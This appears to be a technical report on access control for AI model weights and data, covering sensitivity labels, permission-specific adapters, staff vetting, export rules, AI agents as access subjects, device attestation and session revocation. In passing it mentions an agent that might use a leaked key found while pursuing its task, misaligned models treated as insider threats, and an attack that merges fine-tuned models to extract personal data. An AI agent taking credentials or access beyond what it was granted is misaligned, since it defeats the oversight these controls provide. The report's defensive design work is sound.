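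Differential privacy adds calibrated noise during training to give a mathematical guarantee, mainly for individual records. When its parameter ε is 1, adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e (about 2.7), apart from a small allowance for failure. For a group of 100 related records, that limit grows to e¹⁰⁰, which is no protection. Differential privacy could support removing from a model's label a category that protects individual users, but it would do little for a partner's whole codebase. Bhatt and colleagues argue that protecting large groups properly would take so much noise that the model would no longer be useful.

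They reject probabilistic defences in general and want access checks that can't fail by chance. This is easier to require for fine-tuning, because their rule starts from a publicly available base model. A developer that trains its own base model on licensed text and user data has no unrestricted model to start from, so it must either accept a reviewer's judgement about the risk or keep nearly all its staff away from the model.

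A compromise is to give the weights file and the running model separate labels. The file could keep all three categories while everyone on the Atlas project could query the model through a monitored interface. The reviewer would still accept some risk, since output filters can't detect whether an answer comes from data the user isn't allowed to see.

### Copies, merges and by-products

The same rule applies to artifacts made from models, provided someone identifies all the inputs. In the table, "tuned Atlas" is the model labelled (3, {atlas, health, partner-code}).

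| New artifact | Inputs | Label before review |
|---|---|---|
| Quantised copy of tuned Atlas | Tuned Atlas, plus any data used to calibrate the rounding | Same as tuned Atlas, plus any categories from the calibration data |
| Merge of tuned Atlas with a model labelled (3, {legal}) | Both models | (3, {atlas, health, partner-code, legal}) |
| Adapter trained on the medical conversations | Atlas base model and the conversations | (3, {atlas, health}) |
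| Small model distilled from tuned Atlas | Tuned Atlas and the prompts | Same as tuned Atlas, plus any categories from the prompts |
| Synthetic data written by tuned Atlas | Tuned Atlas and the prompts | Same as tuned Atlas, plus any categories from the prompts |
| Log of an evaluation of the base model | Base model and the held-out questions | (3, {atlas, held-out}) |

Recording the data level and the capability level separately helps when a model is distilled. A small model distilled from a level 4 teacher starts at level 4, although it may be far less capable. Tests of the small model can justify a lower level if the teacher was at level 4 only because of its abilities, but not if level 4 data went into the teacher. The same applies to a copy that has lost much of its ability through heavy quantisation.

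If applied strictly, the rule would also prevent a developer from selling access to an unreleased model, because every answer would be at least level 3. A developer that offers the model to the public is therefore, in effect, deciding to lower the label on individual answers. That decision shouldn't automatically cover a million saved answers, which a rival could use for distillation.

A merged model's level is straightforward to determine, but earlier test results may no longer hold. Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, describe a known attack in which someone merges a maliciously fine-tuned model with an ordinary one to extract personal information. A merged model therefore needs its own extraction test, even if all its parents passed.

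Synthetic data is the easiest of these artifacts to review because people and scanning tools can read it and find names and record numbers, though they may miss a partner's method described in new words. Evaluation logs contain the test questions, so the "held-out" category correctly keeps the logs from the team training the model. If that team needs the results, the developer can put the scores in a separate file without the questions and have someone review its label.

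### Keeping restricted data in separate adapters

A developer can avoid some of this accumulation by training a separate adapter on each restricted dataset, leaving the base model unchanged, and loading only the adapters that the user has permission for. The most common kind of adapter, called LoRA, replaces a large update to a weight matrix with the product of two thin matrices. For an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix and a thin dimension (the rank) of 16, the adapter stores about 262,000 numbers instead of 67 million.

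With the permissions assumed above, about 80 staff could use the Atlas base model, 32 could add the health adapter, 32 could add the partner-code adapter, and 13 could add both. If the developer trained everything into one model, only those 13 could use it.

Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Permissioned LLMs*, tested this approach on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, using five datasets divided into three to ten "security domains". A domain is a set of records that need the same permissions. A system outside the model authenticates the user and selects the right adapter, so users can't switch to another one by prompting the model. Every answer therefore comes only from the base model and adapters trained on data the user may see. This guarantee covers the fine-tuning data but not restricted data already in the base model.

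Users with access to several domains are harder to serve. Jayaraman and colleagues compared three methods on pairs of domains, measuring how much more often the model answered exactly right with the permitted adapters than with those for other domains. These are the results for Llama on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Method | Gap in exact answers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Activate both adapters and average their effects | 0.20 | Quality collapses beyond two domains |
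| Merge the adapters in advance | 0.18 | Quality falls as domains are added |
| Train a new adapter on both domains together | 0.59 | Each combination needs its own training run |

The third method preserves the most knowledge, but it could require an adapter for each combination of domains. There are up to 2ⁿ combinations of n domains, so ten domains could require 1,023 adapters. Jayaraman and colleagues expect real organisations to need far fewer. They also report that their approach doesn't scale well beyond a handful of domains and can't handle deep hierarchies that overlap. They ran each fine-tuning setup only once.

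Shaaban and Elmahallawy's design, LOCKET, places the choice of adapter closer to the model. A secret token at the start of the prompt selects an adapter that can reveal private information, and requests without the token go to an adapter trained to hide it. In their tests on models of up to 8 billion parameters, the selector chose correctly every time, and the unauthorised route leaked substantially less personal information. They assume that an attacker sees only the model's answers. Someone who copied the revealing adapter could bypass the token, so the adapter file still needs its full label.

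Larger components can be separated too. *FlexOlmo* (2025) describes a model made of "experts", components trained separately on closed datasets, which a developer can add or leave out later. The combined model scored 41% better on average than one trained only on public data. If a developer left out the expert trained on news data, for example, the model would no longer need the news data's category.

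*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that knowledge is spread throughout a network, and that splitting the parameters by permission is impractical because it damages general ability. It proposes steering the model's internal activations according to the user's permissions instead, while *No More, No Less* proposes limiting which internal computations a request can reach. The objection to splitting parameters is strongest for knowledge already mixed together in a base model. It matters less for an adapter trained from the start on one dataset, although the poor results from merging adapters suggest that adapters also interfere with one another.

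### Whether a platform can do the calculation

Databricks, which sells a widely used data platform, has automated part of this work for tables. Its *What's new with Unity Catalog at Data + AI Summit 2026* (2026) announced "tag propagation" as a private preview in June, and the Databricks documentation now lists the feature as a beta. It copies tags from source tables and columns to the tables and views that people build from them, so a "health" tag can follow medical records through several rounds of cleaning.

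It doesn't yet extend to models. The documentation lists only tables and columns, so a model trained on a table tagged "health" won't receive the tag automatically. The platform allows tags on registered models and model versions, according to Databricks' *Apply tags to Unity Catalog securable objects*, and its new attribute-based grant policies for models could use them. A developer could therefore add a step to its training jobs that reads the tags on every input, combines them, adds the capability level and writes the result to the new model version. The step should run before anyone can load the model, because the version has no label for a rule to test until the step runs.

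## Attributes of people and AI agents

An access decision depends on both the label on the weights or data and facts about the person or AI agent requesting access. Those facts change more often than labels do. People move between projects, contracts expire, and a researcher's AI agents may keep sending requests long after the researcher has gone home.

### Where each fact comes from

Six facts about a person matter most for access to weights. No single system holds all six, so each one needs an authoritative source, the record that prevails when two systems disagree. An AI developer might arrange them as follows:

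| Attribute | Authoritative source | Route to the PDP | How it becomes stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project membership | Staff directory, edited by project leads | Directory lookup or login token | Someone moves and keeps the old project |
| Clearance | Security team's vetting records | Lookup | A review lowers it, or rescreening is overdue |
| Employment status | Human resources (HR) system | Lookup, plus an immediate alert when someone leaves | A manager reports a departure late |
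| Training completed | Course records | Daily copy into the directory | The certificate expires |
| Nationality, where export law requires it | Export-compliance office | Lookup of a yes-or-no answer for each controlled item | Citizenship, residency or the law changes |
| Stated purpose | An approved work ticket | Sent with the request, then checked against the ticket | The work ends but the ticket stays open |

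In a lookup, the policy decision point (PDP) fetches an attribute's value from the directory or another source when the request arrives. A login token is a signed record that the company's login service issues when a person logs in, and each fact in it is called a "claim". The PDP can check the signature without contacting another system, but a claim keeps the value it had when the service signed it.

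Some attributes do more harm than others when they are out of date. A one-day lag in training records makes someone who finished a course this morning wait until tomorrow for access, but the same lag in employment records may mean a dismissed employee can still download a checkpoint. HR systems often leave out contractors. For them, an end date works better than a status because "employed = true" remains in place until someone changes it, while access tied to "contract_end = 30 June" expires automatically on 1 July.

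Purpose is the weakest of the six attributes because the requester supplies it, and a thief can enter a false one. It is more reliable when it refers to something another person has approved, such as a ticket to evaluate one Atlas checkpoint. Even an unverified purpose can narrow access: if the researcher gives the purpose as evaluation, the rule can let them run the model but deny them the weights file.

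### How much to trust a value

NIST's guide to attribute quality, Special Publication 800-205, says that a wrong value produces wrong access whether the cause is "complacency, error, delay, or malice". It groups the checks into five areas. Preparation covers which attributes exist and who governs them, and veracity covers whether the values are correct and come from a trustworthy source. Security covers protecting values in storage and in transit. Readiness covers how often they are refreshed and what happens when a source is down. Management includes grouping, delegation, review and logging.

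The guide ranks self-reported values as the least trustworthy, values from authenticated sources higher, and values from original sources, or from authenticated sources with a service agreement, highest. A system can store details about a value's source alongside the value. In one example, a record for "Joe Smith" marks the information as self-reported and lists when it was last updated, who updated it, and which website it came from. That may be good enough for a request for public information, but not for a sensitive system. For Atlas, a rule could accept a self-reported purpose for level 2 files and require an approved ticket for level 3.

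Different departments should control different attributes. In NIST's example, the security office controls clearances and human resources controls names, and NIST says that people should not be able to alter their own clearance. Likewise, a lead who can add people to Atlas should not be able to add themselves to other projects. NIST recommends explicit delegation for this, in which one administrator grants others limited powers to edit attributes. It also suggests that stricter organisations recertify their scheme for validating attributes each year.

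Before adding someone to a project, an administrator should also be able to see which files the change would open. NIST calls this a "before the fact audit". This check matters most when attributes inherit from one another. If "research director" automatically includes membership in every project, one promotion could open every level 3 checkpoint to a person who has no reason to download them.

Attributes of people need agreed names and values, just as labels do. NIST describes one organisation that uses "Job Lead" for the role another calls "Task Lead". An AI developer could face a similar mismatch when it gives a partner's engineers access to a shared dataset, or when it buys another company and merges the two directories.

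### A project change at noon

Suppose a researcher logs in at 9:00 and receives a token that lasts eight hours and contains projects = atlas. At noon, the researcher moves to a project called Borealis, and someone updates the staff record. That update stops the next request for an Atlas checkpoint only if the PDP reads the record. If it reads the token instead, the researcher can download Atlas checkpoints until 17:00 but can't open the Borealis files the new project requires. Most people would notice the refusal and log in again to fix it, but they might never notice the leftover Atlas access, and a dishonest researcher who did notice would not report it.

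The length of the gap depends on the design:

| How the PDP learns the project | When the old value stops working |
|---|---|
| Eight-hour token issued at 9:00 | 17:00 |
| Five-minute token, renewed from the directory | 12:05 at the latest |
| Directory lookup, with answers reused for one minute | 12:01 at the latest |
| Directory lookup, where the directory copies the HR system at midnight | Midnight |

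The last row assumes that someone entered the move in the HR system at noon. If the entry is late, a lookup can be worse than the eight-hour token, because the PDP gets a fresh copy of an old value. Delays add up, so a developer has to measure the time from the actual change to the access decision. The longest delay is often the wait for a manager to fill in the form.

Shorter tokens reduce the gap but must be issued more often. With 200 staff working eight-hour days, eight-hour tokens mean 200 issues a day, and five-minute tokens mean 19,200. Cerbos' *Stale JWT claims in authorization* points out that this extra traffic falls on the login service and may hit its rate limits. Cerbos sells authorisation software and has a commercial interest in decision-time lookups, but this doesn't affect the arithmetic. Shorter tokens also can't eliminate the gap, since a token with no lifetime would amount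 to a lookup on every request.

A sensible division is to keep stable facts, such as the person's staff number, in the token and to look up project, clearance and employment status for anything at level 3 or above. The rule can also set a limit on age:

```
permit if  action = read
      and  resource.project is one of subject.projects
      and  age(subject.projects) <= 5 minutes
      and  subject.clearance >= resource.level
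```

Here "age" should mean the time since the PIP last confirmed the value with its authoritative source. Otherwise someone who has worked on Atlas for two years would fail the test because their record hasn't changed.

Lookups make every decision depend on the directory being available. NIST advises caching a recent set of attributes for emergencies, which would let engineers rescue a failing training run during an outage. But the cache also gives an attacker whose old permission is still stored there a reason to cause an outage. The developer could accept cached values for a day at level 2 but for only 15 minutes at level 4. NIST also warns against updating attributes while a decision is in progress, because the PDP might combine the researcher's old project with a new clearance. Stopping a download that began at 11:59 requires a separate way to end a live session.

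### Clearance and the SenL tiers

The reliability of a clearance depends on the vetting behind it. The fullest public scheme for AI developers is the Sensitivity Levels (SenL) framework, which Thiergart and colleagues build into their draft standard for SL5. The organisation assigns every position one of five tiers based on the position's access to covered models and security-critical infrastructure, and reviews the assignments each year and whenever duties change significantly. The tiers range from SenL-1, for ordinary corporate access, to SenL-5, for custodians of the weights.

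| Tier | Vetting | Duties that the holder accepts |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Background disclosure form | Standard non-disclosure agreement; acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Background disclosure form | Also reports foreign contacts and accepts limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Form, plus verified interviews with the person and their references | Also acknowledges two-person approval and gives notice of travel |
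| SenL-5 | Form, plus the same kinds of interview | Also follows protocols specific to custodians and accepts restrictions after leaving |

The disclosure form is modelled on the SF-86, the US government's security clearance questionnaire, but relies on sources that a private company can lawfully consult. Monitoring also increases with the tier, from periodic criminal-record checks and account audits at the bottom to intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems at the top. Only SenL-5 holders may enter the most protected areas without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be present there at all times.

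The company rescreens SenL-1 staff every 18 months and SenL-5 staff every 13. The difference is modest, so most of the extra assurance for SenL-5 staff has to come from interviews and monitoring. A policy decision point (PDP) can fetch a custodian's clearance in milliseconds, but the background check behind that clearance may be a year old. The draft partly addresses this with continuous monitoring, which can trigger an early rescreening or suspend access when signs of risk appear.

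SenL grades people's positions rather than files, so a SenL tier can't be compared directly with the level on a checkpoint's label, even though both are small numbers. The developer needs an explicit table linking the two. For example, the developer might require SenL-5 to read a level 4 weights file but only SenL-3 to query the same model through a monitored interface. SenL also doesn't replace project membership, since a custodian of one model's weights may not need access to another's.

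Because the tier belongs to the position, the access system needs a second value for how far the person's own vetting has progressed. Someone hired into a SenL-5 post who has completed only the SenL-2 checks should count as SenL-2:

effective tier = min(tier of the position, tier the person has passed)

The draft allows provisional access during vetting if the organisation adds compensating controls. For example, a rule could permit a new custodian to work only under supervision.

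Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough. They call the framework the closest the private sector can feasibly get to government clearance, and say that developers may need classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements or new legal authority to meet the threat. Their doubt is reasonable because the attackers in their threat model are the most capable states, which can supply a recruit with a convincing history and coach the references. They also leave open how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard, and whether companies can do the monitoring in places with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois.

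A working copy of the draft strengthens these doubts. It was last updated on 4 June 2026 and is still numbered 0.1, according to *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The SL5 Task Force's revised *Personnel Screening* offers two paths. One is a formal partnership with a government, which would investigate and approve staff under its own rules. The task force says this gives the strongest assurance but may depend on new legal authority. The other is SenL, which a developer can adopt alone and which keeps the same rescreening intervals as before. The new text no longer describes the disclosure form or the interviews, and it calls vetting at the highest tiers an active area of research. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* still lists the adequacy of private vetting as unresolved.

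### Nationality and export rules

Nationality and trustworthiness should be separate attributes. A foreign researcher may pass every background check and still need a government licence to see certain material, while a US citizen who needs no licence may fail the checks.

Under US export regulations, revealing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, even if the file never leaves the building. This is called a "deemed export". The regulations determine the country by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, not by birthplace. US citizens, green-card holders and people with refugee or asylum status do not count as foreign persons. A nationality field copied from a passport years ago could therefore misclassify someone who has since become a US permanent resident.

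Whether this applies to weights depends on what the control list covers. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule that added to the list the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Exporting them would have required a licence, with some exceptions. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of its requirements, the department announced that it was rescinding the rule. That removed the one simple test, based on training compute, that a developer could have written into a label.

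Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points out that testing a model for its knowledge of chemical or nuclear weapons could release controlled information to whoever runs the test, even if the model itself is not controlled. For Atlas, the test logs might need an export category that the checkpoint lacks.

In June 2026 the US government went further and restricted the use of particular models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 12 June, three days after the company launched Claude Fable 5. He ordered Anthropic to cut off every "foreign national" from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether they were in the United States or abroad, and expressly included the company's own foreign employees. The stated grounds were national security and a disputed flaw that might let people get round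 the model's safeguards. RUSI reports that Anthropic suspended access for all customers to avoid the difficulties of complying.

Such an order is hard to carry out with an ordinary access rule. The order covers running the model as well as reading its weights, so it applies to every customer, and an AI company has little reason to record its customers' nationality. A rule that refuses anyone whose nationality is unknown would therefore refuse nearly everyone. The order also leaves unclear whether "foreign national" includes green-card holders, whom the export regulations exempt, so a lawyer has to settle the definition before an engineer can write the rule.

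Employees are easier to handle because the company knows who they are. Just Security recommends adapting technology control plans, which firms in other export-controlled industries have used for decades. These plans set out which staff may see which technology and how the firm prevents others from accessing it. In an attribute-based system, the export-compliance office could turn the plan into a narrow value such as export_approved = atlas-weapons-tests, with an expiry date to match any licence. The PDP would never receive the person's nationality. If the law changed, the compliance office would recalculate the approvals, and other teams would not have to rewrite their rules. This works only if the office already has the facts it needs, because a company that received an order like the June letter would have no time to collect them.

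### AI agents as subjects

In this report, an AI agent is a program in which a model chooses and carries out steps toward a goal, such as testing 20 checkpoints overnight and writing up the results. An agent has no nationality and can't be interviewed for a background check, but it can read a checkpoint and pass information from it to someone else.

The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it use the researcher's own login. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post by two of its identity specialists, advises against this. The agent can then do everything that the researcher can, and the log can't distinguish one from the other. The post recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and rights, all tied to the person or system that operates it. The PDP then has two subjects to consider. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for delegating access, has an extension that records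 them in separate fields of a token. A simplified one might read:

```
sub:      researcher-417
act:      eval-agent-92
task:     atlas-checkpoint-tests
expires:  18:15
```

"Sub" is the person for whom the agent is working, and "act" is the agent. The safe rule is that the agent gets at most what both of them may have:

permit = permit(person, resource, action, environment) and permit(agent, resource, action, environment)

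Suppose the researcher has clearance 3 and works on Atlas and Borealis, while the developer has approved the agent for level 2 files on Atlas and a third project. For this researcher, the agent can read only level 2 Atlas files. It can't open a level 3 Atlas checkpoint, which the researcher could open alone, or anything from the third project, which it could read for someone else. Without the check on the person, a junior employee could ask a highly privileged agent to fetch files that the employee isn't allowed to see. Security engineers call this the "confused deputy" problem.

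The PDP should run the whole rule once for each subject. Running it only once, on the attributes the two subjects share, gives the right answer for the example above but fails when a rule denies access to people who have a certain attribute. For example, a rule might bar everyone with team = training from the held-out test questions. If a researcher is on that team and the agent isn't, the shared set omits the attribute, and the researcher can read the questions through the agent. Checking the researcher separately blocks the request.

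Agents also hand work to other agents. Each new agent in the chain should add another check, so that rights can shrink along the way but never grow. If the chain loses the identity of the researcher who started it, the last agent's request appears to come from that agent alone. NIST's post mentions a draft specification, Transaction Tokens, as one attempt to carry this information through a chain of people and agents.

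Stale values are a bigger problem with agents because agents work quickly and at all hours. Suppose the researcher starts the overnight tests at 18:00 and loses access to Atlas at 20:00. An agent holding an eight-hour token could keep reading Atlas checkpoints until 02:00. If the PDP looks up the researcher's current projects on every request, the agent's next request fails. NIST's post recommends short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens for agents and warns against long-lived keys, which work for anyone who finds them. An agent searching for a way to finish its task might find such a key in a configuration file. Binding a token to a secret key held by its rightful user makes a stolen copy much less useful.

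Asking the researcher to approve each request is a limited safeguard. The post warns of "consent fatigue", in which people who see too many requests click "allow" without reading them. Approval should therefore not give the agent rights beyond what the rule permits. A rule can reserve human approval for rare actions, such as copying a weights file, where a prompt is unusual enough for someone to read it.

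The intersection rule limits what an agent can access, but not what it remembers. An agent that reads held-out questions for a tester and later helps the training team could repeat them, even though every request was allowed. Starting a fresh agent for each task, with its own identity and an empty memory, would prevent this. NIST's concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026) asks whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task. A developer could give each approved type of agent a lasting identifier and each run a temporary one.

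The concept paper also asks what information an agent's identity should include, and whether to tie it to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. For access to weights, the agent's model version and list of tools seem essential. If a team replaces the model behind "eval-agent-92" with a more capable one, the name stays the same but the earlier safety tests no longer apply, so the agent's clearance should lapse until someone repeats them. SenL doesn't help here because its vetting is designed for people. Thiergart and colleagues treat misaligned or compromised models as a kind of insider threat, but their draft leaves measures specific to such models for later versions.

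Agreed answers will take more time. The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a session listing from the Identiverse conference. By November 2026, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NIST now writes "SI", for "Super Intelligence", in place of "AI") offered a summary of the comments and an online resource hub. The project was still at the planning stage and had not yet released a draft project description.

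Commercial platforms are adding some of the necessary attributes. In June 2026 Databricks announced two kinds, both listed as coming soon in preview. "Identity attributes", such as department, region and clearance, can be copied from a customer's login provider or managed on the platform. "Context attributes" show whether a request comes from an agent, an application or a workspace. Together they could support a rule that lets a cleared researcher download a model but lets that researcher's agent only run it. Applying the intersection rule, however, also requires knowing which agent sent the request and for whom it was working. Copied clearances also have the noon problem, because changes made since the last synchronisation are missing.

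## Attributes of devices, places and sessions

A researcher with the right project and clearance may still be working on an infected laptop, and the malware can copy whatever the researcher opens. Access rules therefore also depend on the circumstances of a request, such as the state of the device, the network, the place and the time. These can change during a session, so it matters how often the system checks them.

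### How a laptop gets its score

Device posture is the measured security state of a device. The Atlas rule reduces it to one yes-or-no value, device.managed. Google uses a finer scale in BeyondCorp, its system for controlling staff access to internal applications. BeyondCorp treats the company's own network as no safer than the public internet, so being in the office doesn't get anyone in. Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues (2016), in *BeyondCorp*, describe how it scores a device:

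1. Programs on the laptop report its operating system version, patches and installed software.
2. An inventory service merges these reports with records from more than 15 sources, including vulnerability scanners and the authority that issues device certificates.
3. A component called the Trust Inferer checks the merged record against a list of requirements and assigns the laptop a trust tier. The top tiers might require an encrypted disk, working management software, the latest security patches and agreement between all the sources.
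4. When a request arrives, a central engine, which acts as the policy decision point (PDP), compares the laptop's tier with the minimum tier for the resource. A gateway then enforces the answer.

For Atlas, the last line of the rule would become:

```
      and  device.tier >= resource.min_device_tier
```

Tiers let an organization reduce a device's access in steps. A laptop that has missed some minor patches might drop to a middle tier and keep access to ordinary business applications. One that lacks a critical patch might reach only the services that repair it, and a stolen one would reach nothing. Google (2019) started with four tiers, from "Untrusted" to "Highly-Privileged Access", and warned that more tiers allow finer rules but confuse the people who apply them.

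If a developer keeps weights only on servers, as RAND recommends, no laptop would qualify to download a checkpoint. A laptop's tier would then determine whether its user can query a model, start a training job or open a restricted dataset.

BeyondCorp calculates tiers in advance, so it can downgrade a device that nobody is using. When Android devices might have had a flaw called Stagefright, Google downgraded them before they could make a request. BeyondCorp also re-evaluates a device that stops reporting. Otherwise, malware could keep the device's tier high by switching off the reporting program.

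### What software can misreport

The reporting program runs on the machine it is measuring. Malware with full control of the operating system can make the program report that every patch is in place. The facts behind a score therefore deserve different amounts of trust:

| Fact | Where it comes from | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Patch level, disk encryption, antivirus results | Software on the laptop | Malware can falsify the report |
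| Assigned owner | Staff enter it by hand | Typing errors, or nobody updates it |
| Open network services | A scanner elsewhere on the network | The scanner sees only what the laptop exposes |
| Identity of the device | A certificate and its secret key | Someone can copy a key kept in an ordinary file, but a security chip makes this much harder |
| Software loaded at start-up | Measurements signed by a security chip | They don't cover what ran afterwards |

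Google's BeyondCorp catches some false device reports by comparing data from different sources. It identifies each device by its certificate, and if the same certificate turns up on a second machine whose serial numbers don't match, the system lowers the trust tier. The certificate alone never grants access. Comparison works less well against malware that falsifies only facts that can't be checked against an outside source, such as whether the antivirus program is running.

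### Zero trust, and the machine that holds the file

BeyondCorp is an early example of zero-trust architecture, in which no request gets access merely because it comes from inside the company's network. NIST set out the principles in Special Publication 800-207. *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Borchert, Howell and colleagues, 2025) describes 19 example systems, built with 24 technology companies from commercial products, that show how the principles work in practice.

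Their design has three continuing processes. The first checks the identity and health of the machine that hosts a resource, from the moment it comes online. The second checks the user and the user's device before opening a session. The third repeats those checks during the session and can end it. In one test scenario, a laptop falls out of compliance mid-session and loses access. In another, a user can edit sensitive data on a company laptop in the office but can only read it from a personal device or from home.

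Two of the first systems checked the health of the requesting laptop and rechecked it during the session, but neither checked the machine that held the resource. For model weights, that machine is the AI developer's storage server or accelerator cluster. An attacker who controls it can copy the weights without making a request that any PDP would evaluate.

Borchert and colleagues also found that companies often have several PDPs that don't share information. One may have data showing that a laptop is out of compliance, while another has data showing that the laptop's user has been behaving suspiciously. In one system, Microsoft's device manager could send its findings to a product from the security company Forescout, but that product couldn't report problems back. An AI developer with separate PDPs for its laptops, cloud storage and training cluster could easily have the same problem.

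### Attestation: making a server's firmware an attribute

Servers need stronger evidence than a program's report about itself, especially when an attacker may control the operating system. Attestation provides signed evidence from hardware about what a machine is running. For an AI accelerator, the specialised chip that runs a model, it typically works like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret identity key into the chip, where the host server can't read it.
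2. As the chip starts, it computes a hash of its firmware, the low-level software that controls it, and stores the result.
3. A verifier sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number together with the stored hashes, which prevents anyone from replaying an old answer.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with a list of approved firmware.
5. Acting as a policy information point, the verifier gives the PDP a value such as accelerator.firmware = approved, with the time of the check.

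A rule can then require that value before a server may load a level 4 checkpoint. A firmware update changes the hash, so the developer has to keep the approved list current. If engineers install an update before adding its hash to the list, the PDP will refuse every updated server.

Under its version of control IA-3, the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires every accelerator in a Weight Enclave to be able to prove its identity and configuration to a remote party, without anyone having to trust the host server. Accelerators that work together must also authenticate each other before they exchange data. Another control calls for continuous checking of attestations, with a log that reveals tampering.

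Chips on sale when the draft appeared in March 2026 did not meet its requirements. On NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, memory isolation and code verification depended on a protected area of the server's main processor, so a flaw there could undermine the accelerator's protection. Commercial threat models also excluded physical attacks. A rule for level 4 weights should therefore require that the server both run approved firmware and be in a guarded room.

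Approved code can also leak data. In what the draft calls a composition attack, someone who controls the host runs a series of operations that are each authorised but together leak the weights. Thiergart and colleagues report that current chips have no mechanism to prevent this. They suggest having firmware enforce an approved order of operations, or allowing only large, pre-checked blocks of code. They list as open questions whether these approaches are feasible for ordinary training and research, and whether suitable chips will arrive in time. The value "approved" therefore identifies the firmware that started, but gives the PDP much less information about what the chip has done since.

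### Login checks and the exposure window

A check at login shows the laptop's state only at that moment. According to the OpenID Foundation (2025), an industry body that writes login standards, sessions often last days or weeks, and services that relied on another company's login had no standard way to learn what had changed since the user logged in.

The exposure window is the time between a laptop becoming unsafe and losing its access. In the worst case:

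exposure window = polling interval + delivery delay + remaining token life

The polling interval is the time between consecutive measurements of the laptop. The delivery delay is the time the result takes to reach the login service or PDP. Remaining token life counts because, as after a project change, the old token works until it expires.

Suppose the management service measures each laptop every 15 minutes, a result takes one minute to arrive, and the login service issues one-hour tokens. If malware switches off disk encryption just after a measurement, and the laptop renews its token just before the bad result arrives, the laptop keeps its access for 15 + 1 + 60 = 76 minutes after encryption is switched off. With random timing, the average is 7.5 + 1 + 30 = 38.5 minutes.

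These illustrative figures show what changes to the design would achieve. The last column assumes a connection of one gigabit per second.

| Design | Worst-case window | Data an attacker could copy |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-hour token | 496 minutes | 3,720 GB |
| One-hour token | 76 minutes | 570 GB |
| Five-minute token | 21 minutes | 158 GB |
| Bad result ends the session at once | 16 minutes | 120 GB |
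| The same, with measurements every minute | 2 minutes | 15 GB |

A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per weight, so only the last two designs would interrupt the copying before it finished. Once token lifetimes are short, the polling interval is the largest part of the window, so shortening them further achieves little. No design in the table would interrupt the copying of a 500 MB adapter, which takes four seconds, so small files need stricter conditions before access begins.

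Osborn and colleagues report that changes typically reached Google's gateways in under a second, though sources that the inventory service had to poll could add several minutes. The formula also holds only if the measurement detects the problem. If the agent misses malware, the window lasts until something else detects it.

Ending a session immediately also requires a policy enforcement point (PEP) that can stop a transfer in progress. If the PEP checks with the PDP only when a download starts, a large download will continue no matter how quickly the warning arrives.

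### Shared Signals and continuous access evaluation

Sending the bad result to every service that needs it is simple when one company has built all of them, as Google had. For products from different vendors, the OpenID Foundation has written a common format. Its Shared Signals Framework defines how a "transmitter", such as a device-management service, sends signed security events to a "receiver", such as a storage platform. The types of event are in a companion document, Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, usually known as CAEP. A simplified event might read:

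```
event:            device-compliance-change
device:           laptop-2281
previous_status:  compliant
current_status:   not-compliant
event_timestamp:  14:05:10
```

Other events signal that a session has ended, that a fact in a token has changed, or that the risk level of a user or device has moved between low, medium and high. The token-change event could also shorten the gap after a project change, because it can carry the new value to services that still hold the old token. The format covers "robotic users" as well as people, so a developer could use it to stop an AI agent's session.

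The compliance event has only two values, so it can't show that a laptop has dropped from tier 4 to tier 3. A developer with four tiers would have to send the new tier as a changed fact in the token, and both products would have to interpret the number the same way. When the storage platform receives an event showing that a laptop has become unsafe, the platform's own rules determine whether it cuts off the download.

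The framework, CAEP and a third specification for account security became final in September 2025, so their text won't change. Tulshibagwale's *Call notes* (2025), from a working group call, record their publication by 2 September. The OpenID Foundation named Apple, IBM and Okta among the adopters. Implementers first tested their products against the final versions of the framework and CAEP at a conference in October 2025 (OpenID Foundation, *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP*, 2025). Support was still partial then. Google's closed beta could receive events but not send them (OpenID Foundation, *Meeting notes*, 2025).

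*CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026), which sets the minimum that products must support to work together, is still a draft. The July 2026 version covers three uses: ending sessions, reporting changed credentials and reporting device compliance. A product needs to support only one of them to conform, so a buyer who cares about laptops has to ask specifically about device compliance. The draft also lets receivers collect events by polling, which adds a second polling interval to the exposure window. Public review began in July, but on 15 September the working group agreed to revise the text and restart the review, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026).

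### Addresses, places, hours and risk scores

An IP address shows which network a request came through, but it is weak evidence of who sent it. An attacker who controls a machine in the office has an office IP address, and a researcher who uses a virtual private network (VPN) may appear to be in another country. BeyondCorp doesn't grant access because of an address, but it can restrict requests from networks known to be malicious, which is a sensible use of weak evidence.

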